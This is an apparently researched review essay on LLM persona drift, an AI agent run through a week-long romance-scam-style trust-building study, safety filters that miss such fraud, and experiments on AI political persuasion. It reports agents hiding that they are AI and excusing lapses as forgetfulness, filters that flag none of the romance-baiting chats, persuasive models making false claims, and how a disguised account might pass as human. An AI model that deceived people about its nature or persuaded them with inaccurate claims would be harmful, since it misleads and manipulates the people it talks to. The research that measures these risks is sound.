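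Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested seven models playing fictional characters for more than 100 exchanges each. The models' knowledge of the character, their style and their ability to stay in the role all declined. They declined faster when users asked for recipes or travel plans than when users interviewed the character about its life. As the personas faded, the models increasingly wrote as they would have without one. After 102 exchanges as the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, one model answered a question about drugs with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant." Larger models also lost some of their character, though less than smaller ones.

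Newer models also drift out of character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Judges rated the symptoms visible in each block of four messages on a scale from 0 to 54. Over 28 messages, half of them from the persona, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Reminding the model of its role slowed the decline, but even with the most effective reminders, which addressed the particular symptoms that had faded, the score fell from 26.6 to 18.9. Part of the decline may be natural, since a real student might also show fewer symptoms once the conversation had moved on, and the study had no human comparison.

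Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *ANIMASK*. They had six models continue 40 stories in character and interviewed the characters at five points. Scores for knowledge, relationships and personality averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the median change over time was zero.

This is probably because Zhang and colleagues asked the characters about themselves, whereas Leins and colleagues rated how characters behaved unprompted. A model can still describe its character correctly after it has stopped acting like it. The stories fit this explanation, since they became flatter and calmer than the authors' own continuations, and only seven of 240 ended with a goal achieved. An account posing as a furious partisan might likewise name the same home town for weeks while sounding less and less angry.

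How far a model drifts from its persona also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three models that had no assigned character. They stayed close to their usual assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in emotional conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The nearest test to politics is *Point of Order* (2025), which simulated long civic deliberations. Personas that relied on a prompt alone drifted more than those with extra training. The trained personas' later contributions were often easier to attribute to the right speaker than their early ones.

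### The romance-baiting study

None of these measurements show whether a person on the other end would notice. Gressel and colleagues studied this in romance-baiting, a fraud in which someone builds a friendship or romance with the victim over weeks and then steers them towards a fake investment.

They began by interviewing five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The low-level workers follow scripts to find targets and build trust, then hand the victim to a senior colleague who extracts the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff worked on the first two stages. The study treats this as the share of scam labour that could be automated,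 though other operations may be organised differently.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to translate, polish their tone and draft replies from the chat history. None of the insiders described an operation in which a model handled the whole trust-building stage by itself. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

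The experiment tested whether an agent could do that stage alone. Volunteers, mostly from a university community, believed they were joining a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer chatted with two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was the agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, but the researchers kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

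Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished and rated both partners on questionnaires about trust and connection. The agent scored higher overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a difference this large would appear by chance in about 7 out of 1,000 such experiments. The agent's lead was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the sense of connection (p = 0.020). Its lead on reliability (p = 0.076) and trust in online communication (p = 0.085) was too small to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard.

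The study's most striking result was that 46% of participants complied with the agent's app request and 18% with the human partners', or about 10 people against 4. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people complied with both. If all 4 who complied with the human also complied with the agent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If none of them did, chance would do so about 18% of the time. The requests also differed, since the agent recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app.

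It isn't clear why the agent did better. Participants had far more contact with it, sending it between 70% and 80% of all their messages, and one described it as "a very good listener". The human partners were doing this as part of their regular work, without a scammer's months of practice or the pressure on trafficked workers. The result therefore shows that an agent can outperform briefly trained people at being attentive for a week, but not that it would outperform professional scammers. The 10 people who dropped out may also have enjoyed the chats less than those who stayed.

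Some participants became suspicious, usually because their partner knew so much, but nearly all of them accepted the agent's denials. The agent forgot a participant's name and introduced itself a second time, but claiming to be forgetful was enough to cover such mistakes. People may take these lapses for ordinary forgetfulness, even though a consistency test would count them as failures.

Yet when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret earlier oddities as warning signs. That could explain why the signs seemed obvious afterward, but it hardly explains 20 correct answers when guessing would have produced about 11. The week of messages evidently contained usable clues, which participants had no reason to look for until they were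 told about the AI. They then did far better than the judges who faced GPT-5 in the 15-minute Turing test, even though those judges knew from the start that one witness was a machine.

### Safeguards

The researchers also tested whether three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, would admit to being AI while playing the agent's persona. They asked each model five questions, 20 times each, and none of the 300 answers acknowledged that it was an AI. Later models may behave differently.

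They then tested three filters that developers use to screen text for harmful content. For ethical reasons, they used invented conversations that GPT-4.1 wrote. Experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the romance-baiting conversations. The table shows the share of conversations in which a filter flagged at least one message.

| Type of conversation (250 each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
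|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Every flag on a romance-baiting conversation was a mistake, including those behind OpenAI's 18.8% figure. In one case, the filter classed a friendly remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Gressel and colleagues therefore put the true detection rate at zero for all three filters. OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly screen for abusive language, but the early stages of this fraud consist of kind messages. The researchers recommend tools that analyze a conversation over many days instead of one message at a time.

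### Requests for a call, a photograph or a meeting

Participants in the experiment had agreed not to send or ask for images, voice notes or calls, which are the most obvious way to check a new friend's identity. The agent therefore never had to invent a reason to refuse.

The limited evidence comes from the interviews. Scam workers support their personas with selected photographs, and for the occasional video call they use face-swapping software or a stand-in. At least three quarters of the 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 reported the use of synthetic faces or voices, including in short "verification" calls, so a brief call is weak proof of identity. But people ran these calls, and the study did not test whether an agent could manage one alone. Software also can't attend a meeting in person, so the operator would have to make excuses or send somebody.

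### From friendship to politics

The study's results apply best to an influence operation that befriends people privately and brings up politics later. Even there, installing a free app is a small favour, and someone who would do it for a friend might not change their vote if that friend asked. The participants had also promised to chat every day, whereas a stranger online can stop replying.

The agent would lose some of its advantages in an open political argument. It won trust by being warm and interested, which is close to how chat models behave by default. But a partisan has to disagree with people, and participants in the group experiment by Yan, Jin and colleagues trusted contrarian agents less than supportive ones.

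A false identity is easier to keep up on a forum in other respects. Few people there ask for a video call, expect an answer within minutes or find it odd if an account ignores a personal question. However, posts on a public forum usually stay up, so anyone who doubts an account can search everything it has posted for contradictions, such as claims to have different jobs. The WhatsApp agent only had to be consistent with what one person remembered from the past week.

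## How sustained argument changes political opinions

The largest test of whether conversations with language models change people's political opinions is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 19 models argued with people in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models' size, training, instructions and the information they had about the other person to estimate how much each affected persuasion.

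The experiments had 76,977 participants in total. Some people took part in more than one, and the number of different people was 42,357.

### From the first rating to the last

The researchers recruited adults through Prolific between December 2024 and May 2025. They randomly assigned each participant a policy, such as cutting the UK's carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" rating and averaged the three ratings. Participants also explained their view in their own words.

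Most participants then talked with a model instructed to persuade them to support the policy, or to strengthen their support if they already agreed, without revealing this aim. Most of the control group chatted with a model about a harmless subject such as dogs or printed books. Conversations lasted two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could stop after two turns for the same pay.

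Afterwards, participants repeated the three ratings, explained any change and read a debriefing. The researchers adjusted for each participant's first rating when they estimated the persuasive effect.

Excluding an opening round that covered only ten issues, the effect averaged 9.4 points. Among people who initially disagreed with the policy, it was 15.2 points. Part of that difference arises because someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points.

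### Conversations and written messages

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4o raised support by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model raised it by 2.94 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message raised support by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.60 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues report conversation's advantage as 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The first percentage doesn't quite match the point figures, because 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, but conversation was clearly more persuasive with both models.

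This doesn't show that the exchange itself made the difference. Reading 200 words takes about a minute, while the average conversation took nine, so people who talked to a model also saw far more argument. A fairer comparison would use a written message as long as the conversation.

A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. The effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17, or 36% of its original size. In further conversations on a wider range of issues, the effect fell from 8.99 points to 3.75, so 42% of it remained. These remaining effects matter because a rating given straight after a chat may partly reflect a wish to please the researchers, and that wish should have faded a month later.

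The written message's effect fell less, from 6.05 points to 3.00, so after a month it was almost level with the conversation's. Given the margins of error, the true difference could be nearly two points in either direction. Still, there is no good evidence that the extra persuasion from a single conversation lasts. An account that returns to the same person week after week might do better, but these experiments did not test repeated contact.

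### Model size and ordinary training

Some people fear that AI will keep getting more persuasive as companies build larger models. To test this, the researchers compared models by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in their first round of training. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). At that rate, a hundred times the compute would add about 3.2 points.

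The clearest evidence that larger models are more persuasive comes from open models, which outsiders can download and train further. The researchers gave ten of them the same further training on 100,000 ordinary conversations, so the main remaining difference was size. The smallest, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and shifted opinion by 1.2 points, which could be chance. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters shifted opinion by 5.2 and 8.7 points, respectively.

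Size predicted persuasiveness much less well among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. For these models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 0.32 points, with an interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 1.9. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3, though both are probably much larger models.

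The March version also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.50 points in a direct comparison. The two are probably the same size and differ in their post-training, so OpenAI's changes over seven months increased persuasion more than a hundredfold increase in compute would be expected to. Companies keep these methods private, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible. This gap also makes the trend for size a weak basis for predicting how persuasive models released since spring 2025 are.

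### Choosing among candidate replies

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Their simpler method was to train open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

The method that worked used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations, cut off at different points, to predict how far the participant's opinion would eventually move. In the second experiment, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The third experiment used 20 candidates.

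Selecting replies in this way added 2.32 points to the open models' effect, which was 7.3 points without it. The effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, slightly above the 8.6 points for the August version of GPT-4o in the same experiment.

A model of that size can run on a laptop, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But their own system also relied on a reward model, a specially trained GPT-4o that ran on OpenAI's servers. The training data for that reward model came from tens of thousands of paid conversations with ratings before and after. Anyone trying to copy the result cheaply would need substitutes for both the reward model and its data.

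The reward model helped the companies' own models much less, with an average gain of 0.63 points. The researchers suspect this is because these models' candidate replies are more alike, which leaves less to choose from.

### Instructions and personal details

In each conversation the model followed one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The others described strategies from research on persuasion, such as "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. The table shows the results for about 25,600 conversations with GPT-4o in the first experiment. Here, a claim is a statement that a fact-checker could check.

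| Instruction to the model | Effect compared with the basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Supply facts and evidence | +2.65 | 8.0 |
| Argue like a parliamentary debater | +1.11 | 3.9 |
| Mix any of the strategies | +0.86 | 3.4 |
| Tell stories about people | +0.75 | 2.2 |
| Show that others agree | +0.21 | 3.3 |
| Basic prompt | 0 | 1.6 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.25 | 1.0 |
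| Deep canvassing | −0.68 | 0.9 |

Telling the model to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by an average of 10.60 points across all three experiments, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did reliably worse than giving the model no strategy.

These results support the view that new information moves most people somewhat in its direction, whatever they believed before. Some political psychologists would have expected the opposite, because they think people resist facts that threaten their political side and that a persuader should appeal to identity and values instead. The results don't show that listening or storytelling fails when a person does it, because participants may have found sympathy less convincing from a model.

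Giving the models personal data made them only slightly more persuasive. In the first experiment, the researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and written explanation. In the later experiments, they added details such as age, gender, education and party, and also used all of this information in training. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version added as much as one point.

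This small figure counts against the theory that a campaign can transform its results by profiling each voter. But it may be small partly because people in a conversation soon reveal what they think and why, so even a model that starts with no information about them can adapt its arguments after a message or two.

### Claim density

The most persuasive prompts in the table were mostly those that made the model state the most factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the number of claims explains much of the persuasion. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in one conversation, by having GPT-4o pick out every such claim. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages, and their counts correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (0.87).

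For each prompt, the researchers compared the average number of claims with participants' average final opinion. Each additional claim went with a rise of 0.30 points. Suppose two models argue that the UK should lift its two-child cap on benefits, and one makes 5 claims per conversation while the other makes 15. The expected difference is:

(15 − 5) × 0.30 = 3 points

If support averages 60 among people who talked to the first model, it should average about 63 among those who talked to the second.

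The researchers compared prompts because comparing individual conversations would have been misleading. A participant interested in the subject may ask more questions, receive more claims in reply and also be more willing to reconsider. The software assigned prompts at random, so interested people were equally likely to get any of them. The differences in opinion between the groups were therefore caused by the prompts.

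But this doesn't show that the number of claims caused the persuasion. An instruction to supply evidence can also make a model sound more confident, name more studies, write longer replies or deal with objections more directly. Any of these could persuade people while the number of claims also rose, and with only eight prompts, their effects are hard to separate. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, which allows for anything from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one.

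Some of the study's results also fit badly with a fixed gain of 0.30 points per claim. In the third experiment, models made 21.8 claims per conversation when told to supply evidence and 4.3 under the basic prompt. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims should have added 5.2 points, but the actual difference was 2.8. Each further claim may add less once someone has heard a dozen.

In the same experiment, models that tried to show that others agreed made 12 claims per conversation, almost three times as many as under the basic prompt, but persuaded people slightly less. The reward model increased the open models' persuasive effect by 2.32 points, but the 1.15 claims it added per conversation account for only about 0.35 points of that. It must have been selecting mainly for something other than the number of claims.

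Claim density is still the best single explanation in the data. The researchers estimate that it accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested, and 75% among the companies' own models. To settle whether claim density causes the effect, an experiment would have to change the number of claims while keeping length, tone and everything else the same.

### The cost in accuracy

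The researchers then used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. These ratings also agreed well with those of the human fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims counted as accurate, but most changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
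|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Open models trained to imitate successful conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Large Llama model told to invent evidence instead of only supplying it | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

Instructing models to supply evidence made some of them much less accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under the other prompts and 62% under this one. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, so the typical number of false claims rose from about two to more than nine. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. The exact percentages are uncertain, since they differ between the two experiments, but accuracy fell in both.

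Newer models were not necessarily more truthful. The share of claims that were inaccurate was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

The evidence suggests that the models did not persuade people by lying to them. The Llama model instructed to invent evidence was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. David Rand, an author of the study, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The false claims probably arise because a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones and adds claims that only sound right.

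The comparison with invented evidence is limited because telling the model to lie raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that lied much more, or chose its lies more carefully, might have had a different effect. A person who hears nine false statements may also keep believing them, even if it was the true statements that persuaded them.

Finally, the researchers estimated how persuasive a language model would be if someone combined every advantage. They used a statistical model to predict which combinations of language model, training, instructions and personal data would persuade best, then looked at the actual results of the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasion.

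| | All conversations | The 500 with the highest predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who disagreed at the start | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

An average conversation therefore contained about one false claim, while the most persuasive conversations contained about seven each. An effect of 26 points would move a typical opponent, starting from a rating of 30, past the midpoint of the scale, at least temporarily. The one-month follow-up covered only GPT-4o in the first experiment, so nobody knows how much of these larger shifts would last.

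### Voters in three elections

People may change their opinion on rail investment more easily than their choice of president. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether voters' choice of candidate could be changed before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The paper came out in *Nature* on the same day as the British study, and Hause Lin and David Rand worked on both.

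Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (one leading candidate) to 100 (the other). The researchers randomly assigned them to a short conversation with a model that argued for one of the two, then asked for their preference again. In all three countries, the models moved voters towards the candidate they had liked less. Lin and colleagues point out that the shifts were larger than those typically seen from video adverts.

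Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's advocate with people who talked to the rival's advocate.

| Election | Candidate the model supported | Increase in the share who would vote for that candidate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
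| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These figures cannot be compared directly with the British ones, because they are based on how many people changed their stated vote, whereas the British study measured movement along a scale of opinion. This comparison also had no neutral control group, so each figure combines the effect of one model with the opposite effect of the other. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points from before the conversation to after it among people who talked to the model arguing for her, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the model arguing for him.

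The American shifts may have been smaller because people learn less from a conversation about politicians they already know well, and most American voters probably knew a lot about Trump by late 2024. Talking to a model on their own side also made supporters of either candidate slightly more likely to say they would vote, by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The increase came mainly from people who had not already been certain to vote.

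Lin and colleagues also told some of their models to avoid facts and evidence, which bears on claim density. In Canada, the model arguing for Poilievre raised his support by 7.2 percentage points in its normal form and by 2.5 without facts. This supports the idea that much of the persuasive effect comes from information, but the same restriction made no reliable difference to the vote for Carney or for either candidate in Poland. Models in Poland that did not personalise their arguments did about as well as those that did, which agrees with the British finding.

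The models made false claims despite instructions to be truthful, and Lin and colleagues found that models supporting right-wing candidates made more of them. According to a summary of the paper, about a third of the persuasive effect remained after more than a month, which is close to the 36% to 42% that remained in the British study.

### What participants knew about their partner

Influence operations hide that a machine is writing, and neither study reproduced that. In the elections study, participants knew that they were talking to an AI and that it would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. Participants in the British study were told less. The consent form said that they might talk to an AI model, and the debriefing confirmed afterwards that they had. Many probably guessed that it was an AI, especially as an earlier question asked how much they trusted technologies like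 ChatGPT, but the model had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

Concealing that a writer is an AI could make it more or less persuasive. People may be more guarded with a program they know is arguing for a candidate than with someone they take for another voter. But they may also be more willing to accept a statistic from an AI than from a stranger on a forum, because they assume the AI draws on many sources.

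The most persuasive style also makes a model easier to recognize as a machine. The models in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests did best at passing as human when they posed as a casual young person who used slang, and such a person would not normally produce 20 facts about pension policy in nine minutes. An operator who wants an account to pass as human may therefore have to make fewer factual claims, even though packing in many of them worked so well in these experiments.

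## Language models against skilled human persuaders

The 9-point shifts in the British study of 2025 would be less remarkable if a skilled person could produce them too. Earlier models and skilled people were about evenly matched. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 formal debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Independent raters judged the model the winner 51.2% of the time, but they were scoring the quality of the debating, which doesn't show whether either side changed anyone's mind.

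Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured changes of opinion instead, using newer models and human persuaders who had good reasons to try hard. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in which a model or a human tried to persuade one of 6,923 people.

### Five groups of human persuaders

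The first three experiments measured persuasion the same way as the 2025 study, but used 10 UK policy positions and included human persuaders as well as models. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and followed the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which was to supply facts and evidence.

The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, so the conversations were more like those with a covert account than the ones in the election experiments were. They also did not ask participants to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. As a result, nobody knows how many participants mistook a model for a human.

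The human persuaders were ordinary Prolific workers, talented amateurs, elite debaters and professional canvassers. To find the talented amateurs, the researchers held a three-week tournament for 1,154 people and kept the best 87. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the 10 policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

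Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the models. Persuaders who matched the models would have earned a £15 bonus per conversation, but the debaters averaged about £8.50.

| Persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (points) | Models' lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
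|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

The models' effect was about 13 points. Their lead over the coached debaters is calculated from the second experiment alone, where the models did slightly better than their overall average. Their lead over the debaters before coaching, also measured within a single experiment, was 6.0 points.

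Group averages could conceal a few people who were more persuasive than the models. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the models. Their method pulls extreme results towards the group average, which makes exceptional persuaders harder to find. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the models', fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

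The human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, values or open questions in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were about as persuasive as the ones based on facts, so this approach does not explain why the humans lost to the language models.

Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the models that had beaten them. They could practise against a model, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the model would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies they had made about 3 before. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

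The rules of the chat may have put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. Nobody could copy and paste, and persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they also prevented debaters from pasting in their research. Everyone was also persuading strangers in writing. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the models' lead probably does not extend to persuasion in the wider world, which also includes building relationships and capturing attention.

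### Donations to charity

Moving a slider costs participants no money, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with a model about an unrelated subject, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023, which should have given them an advantage. Claude had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

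People who talked to the model gave 21.3p more on average than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The difference between the model and the canvassers was 14.7p (95% interval 11.3p to 18.1p). The model persuaded more people to give, and the people who gave also donated larger amounts.

This shows that the models' lead extends beyond stated opinions. But the sum was small, participants had only just received it, and the canvassers could not use their voice or physical presence, which canvassing normally relies on.

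### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants back, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their policies again, typically 10 months after the conversation.

| | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

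About 14% of the models' effect remained, compared with 36% to 42% after one month in the 2025 study. The models' lead over people had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still statistically significant. In the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later and could no longer detect any effect from either the model or the canvassers.

The effect of a single conversation in January would therefore be very small by an election in November. An influence operation would have to talk to people shortly before the vote or, if repeated conversations help at all, talk to them several times.

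### Frontier models and campaign videos

In the first of two experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), some Americans chatted with a model that argued for letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay the lower college tuition charged to state residents. Others watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person making the case. The chats raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5.

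The comparison was uneven because the video gave everyone the same short speech, while the models typically wrote more than 600 words and could answer objections. A person with the same time and chance to reply might have done much better than the video. The comparison is still useful to a campaign choosing between chatbots and adverts. The researchers had planned a second video, on the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page, so they used a figure from an earlier experiment for that issue.

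The comparison among models is more informative because they all performed the same task. In the second experiment, with 6,157 people, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The order was the same on both issues, although the differences between models ranked next to each other are small enough that they could be due to chance.

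The instruction to supply facts, which Chen and colleagues copied from the 2025 study, raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. The older GPT-4.1 had also done worse with it in the first experiment. Without the instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to do something specific, such as sign a petition. People shifted more in conversations with such appeals, but the model may have made them mainly to people who were already starting to agree.

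### Human length at human speed

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models write at a human pace to test how much of the models' lead depended on this difference.

The software held back each of these models' messages for a random time averaging 92 seconds. Length was harder to control, because models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, based on how much it had written so far:

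new target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the intended average length, 51 words, *p* is the share of the planned conversations finished, and *M* is the model's average so far. If a model had finished 40% of its conversations with an average of 60 words, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. The models averaged 55 words in the end.

| | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted models (points) |
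|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted models | 294 | under 1 | 0 |
| Restricted models | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |

When the models were restricted, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the models'. Conversations with restricted and unrestricted models had almost the same number of exchanges, so the lead did not disappear because people got bored and left.

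The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the restricted models about 12 points lower for the strength of their arguments and for how much participants felt they had learned. Ratings for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to were 6 to 7 points lower. The only reported rating that rose was how human the partner seemed, which went up by 7.5 points.

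Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that models are more persuasive than people because they deliver more information. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect when measured on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasive effect between people and models.

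But the restriction made messages both shorter and slower, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed. Such messages contain fewer claims and give people more time to think of objections.

The debaters' figures also suggest that the number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. After coaching, the debaters made fewer than 5 claims per conversation, while the restricted models made about 12 and moved opinion no further. The debaters may have chosen their claims better, or people may have responded to something else in the debaters' writing.

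In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) shortened a model's messages without slowing their delivery. The model argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Telling it to be as brief as possible cut its text per conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and its claims from 26 to 18. Belief fell by 13.8 points with the short version and 10.9 with the long one, so brevity did not make the model detectably less persuasive.

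The two results are compatible. The brief version still averaged almost 200 words per message, more than three times as many as a restricted model or a debater wrote. Costello and colleagues could also detect only losses of about 6 points or more. Halving a long message may reduce its persuasive effect only slightly, while cutting it to a fifth and adding a minute and a half of waiting reduces the effect considerably.

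### What a human pace costs a disguised account

People easily recognise the fact-heavy style as a chatbot's. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a model that used it. Even without a label, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. In a live chat, an account posing as a person would have to write less and more slowly to avoid detection, and would lose much of the model's advantage.

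A restricted model would still be persuasive. The restricted models lost about 30% of their effect but kept nearly 10 points, as much as the coached debaters and about twice as much as random laypeople. The laypeople are probably the best match for the people an account would compete with in an ordinary political chat.

Fully disguising a model as human might reduce its persuasiveness more than these restrictions did. The restricted models wrote at human length and speed, but the rating of how human they seemed did not test whether they fooled anyone. Nobody has measured how persuasive the slang-using character from the Turing tests is.

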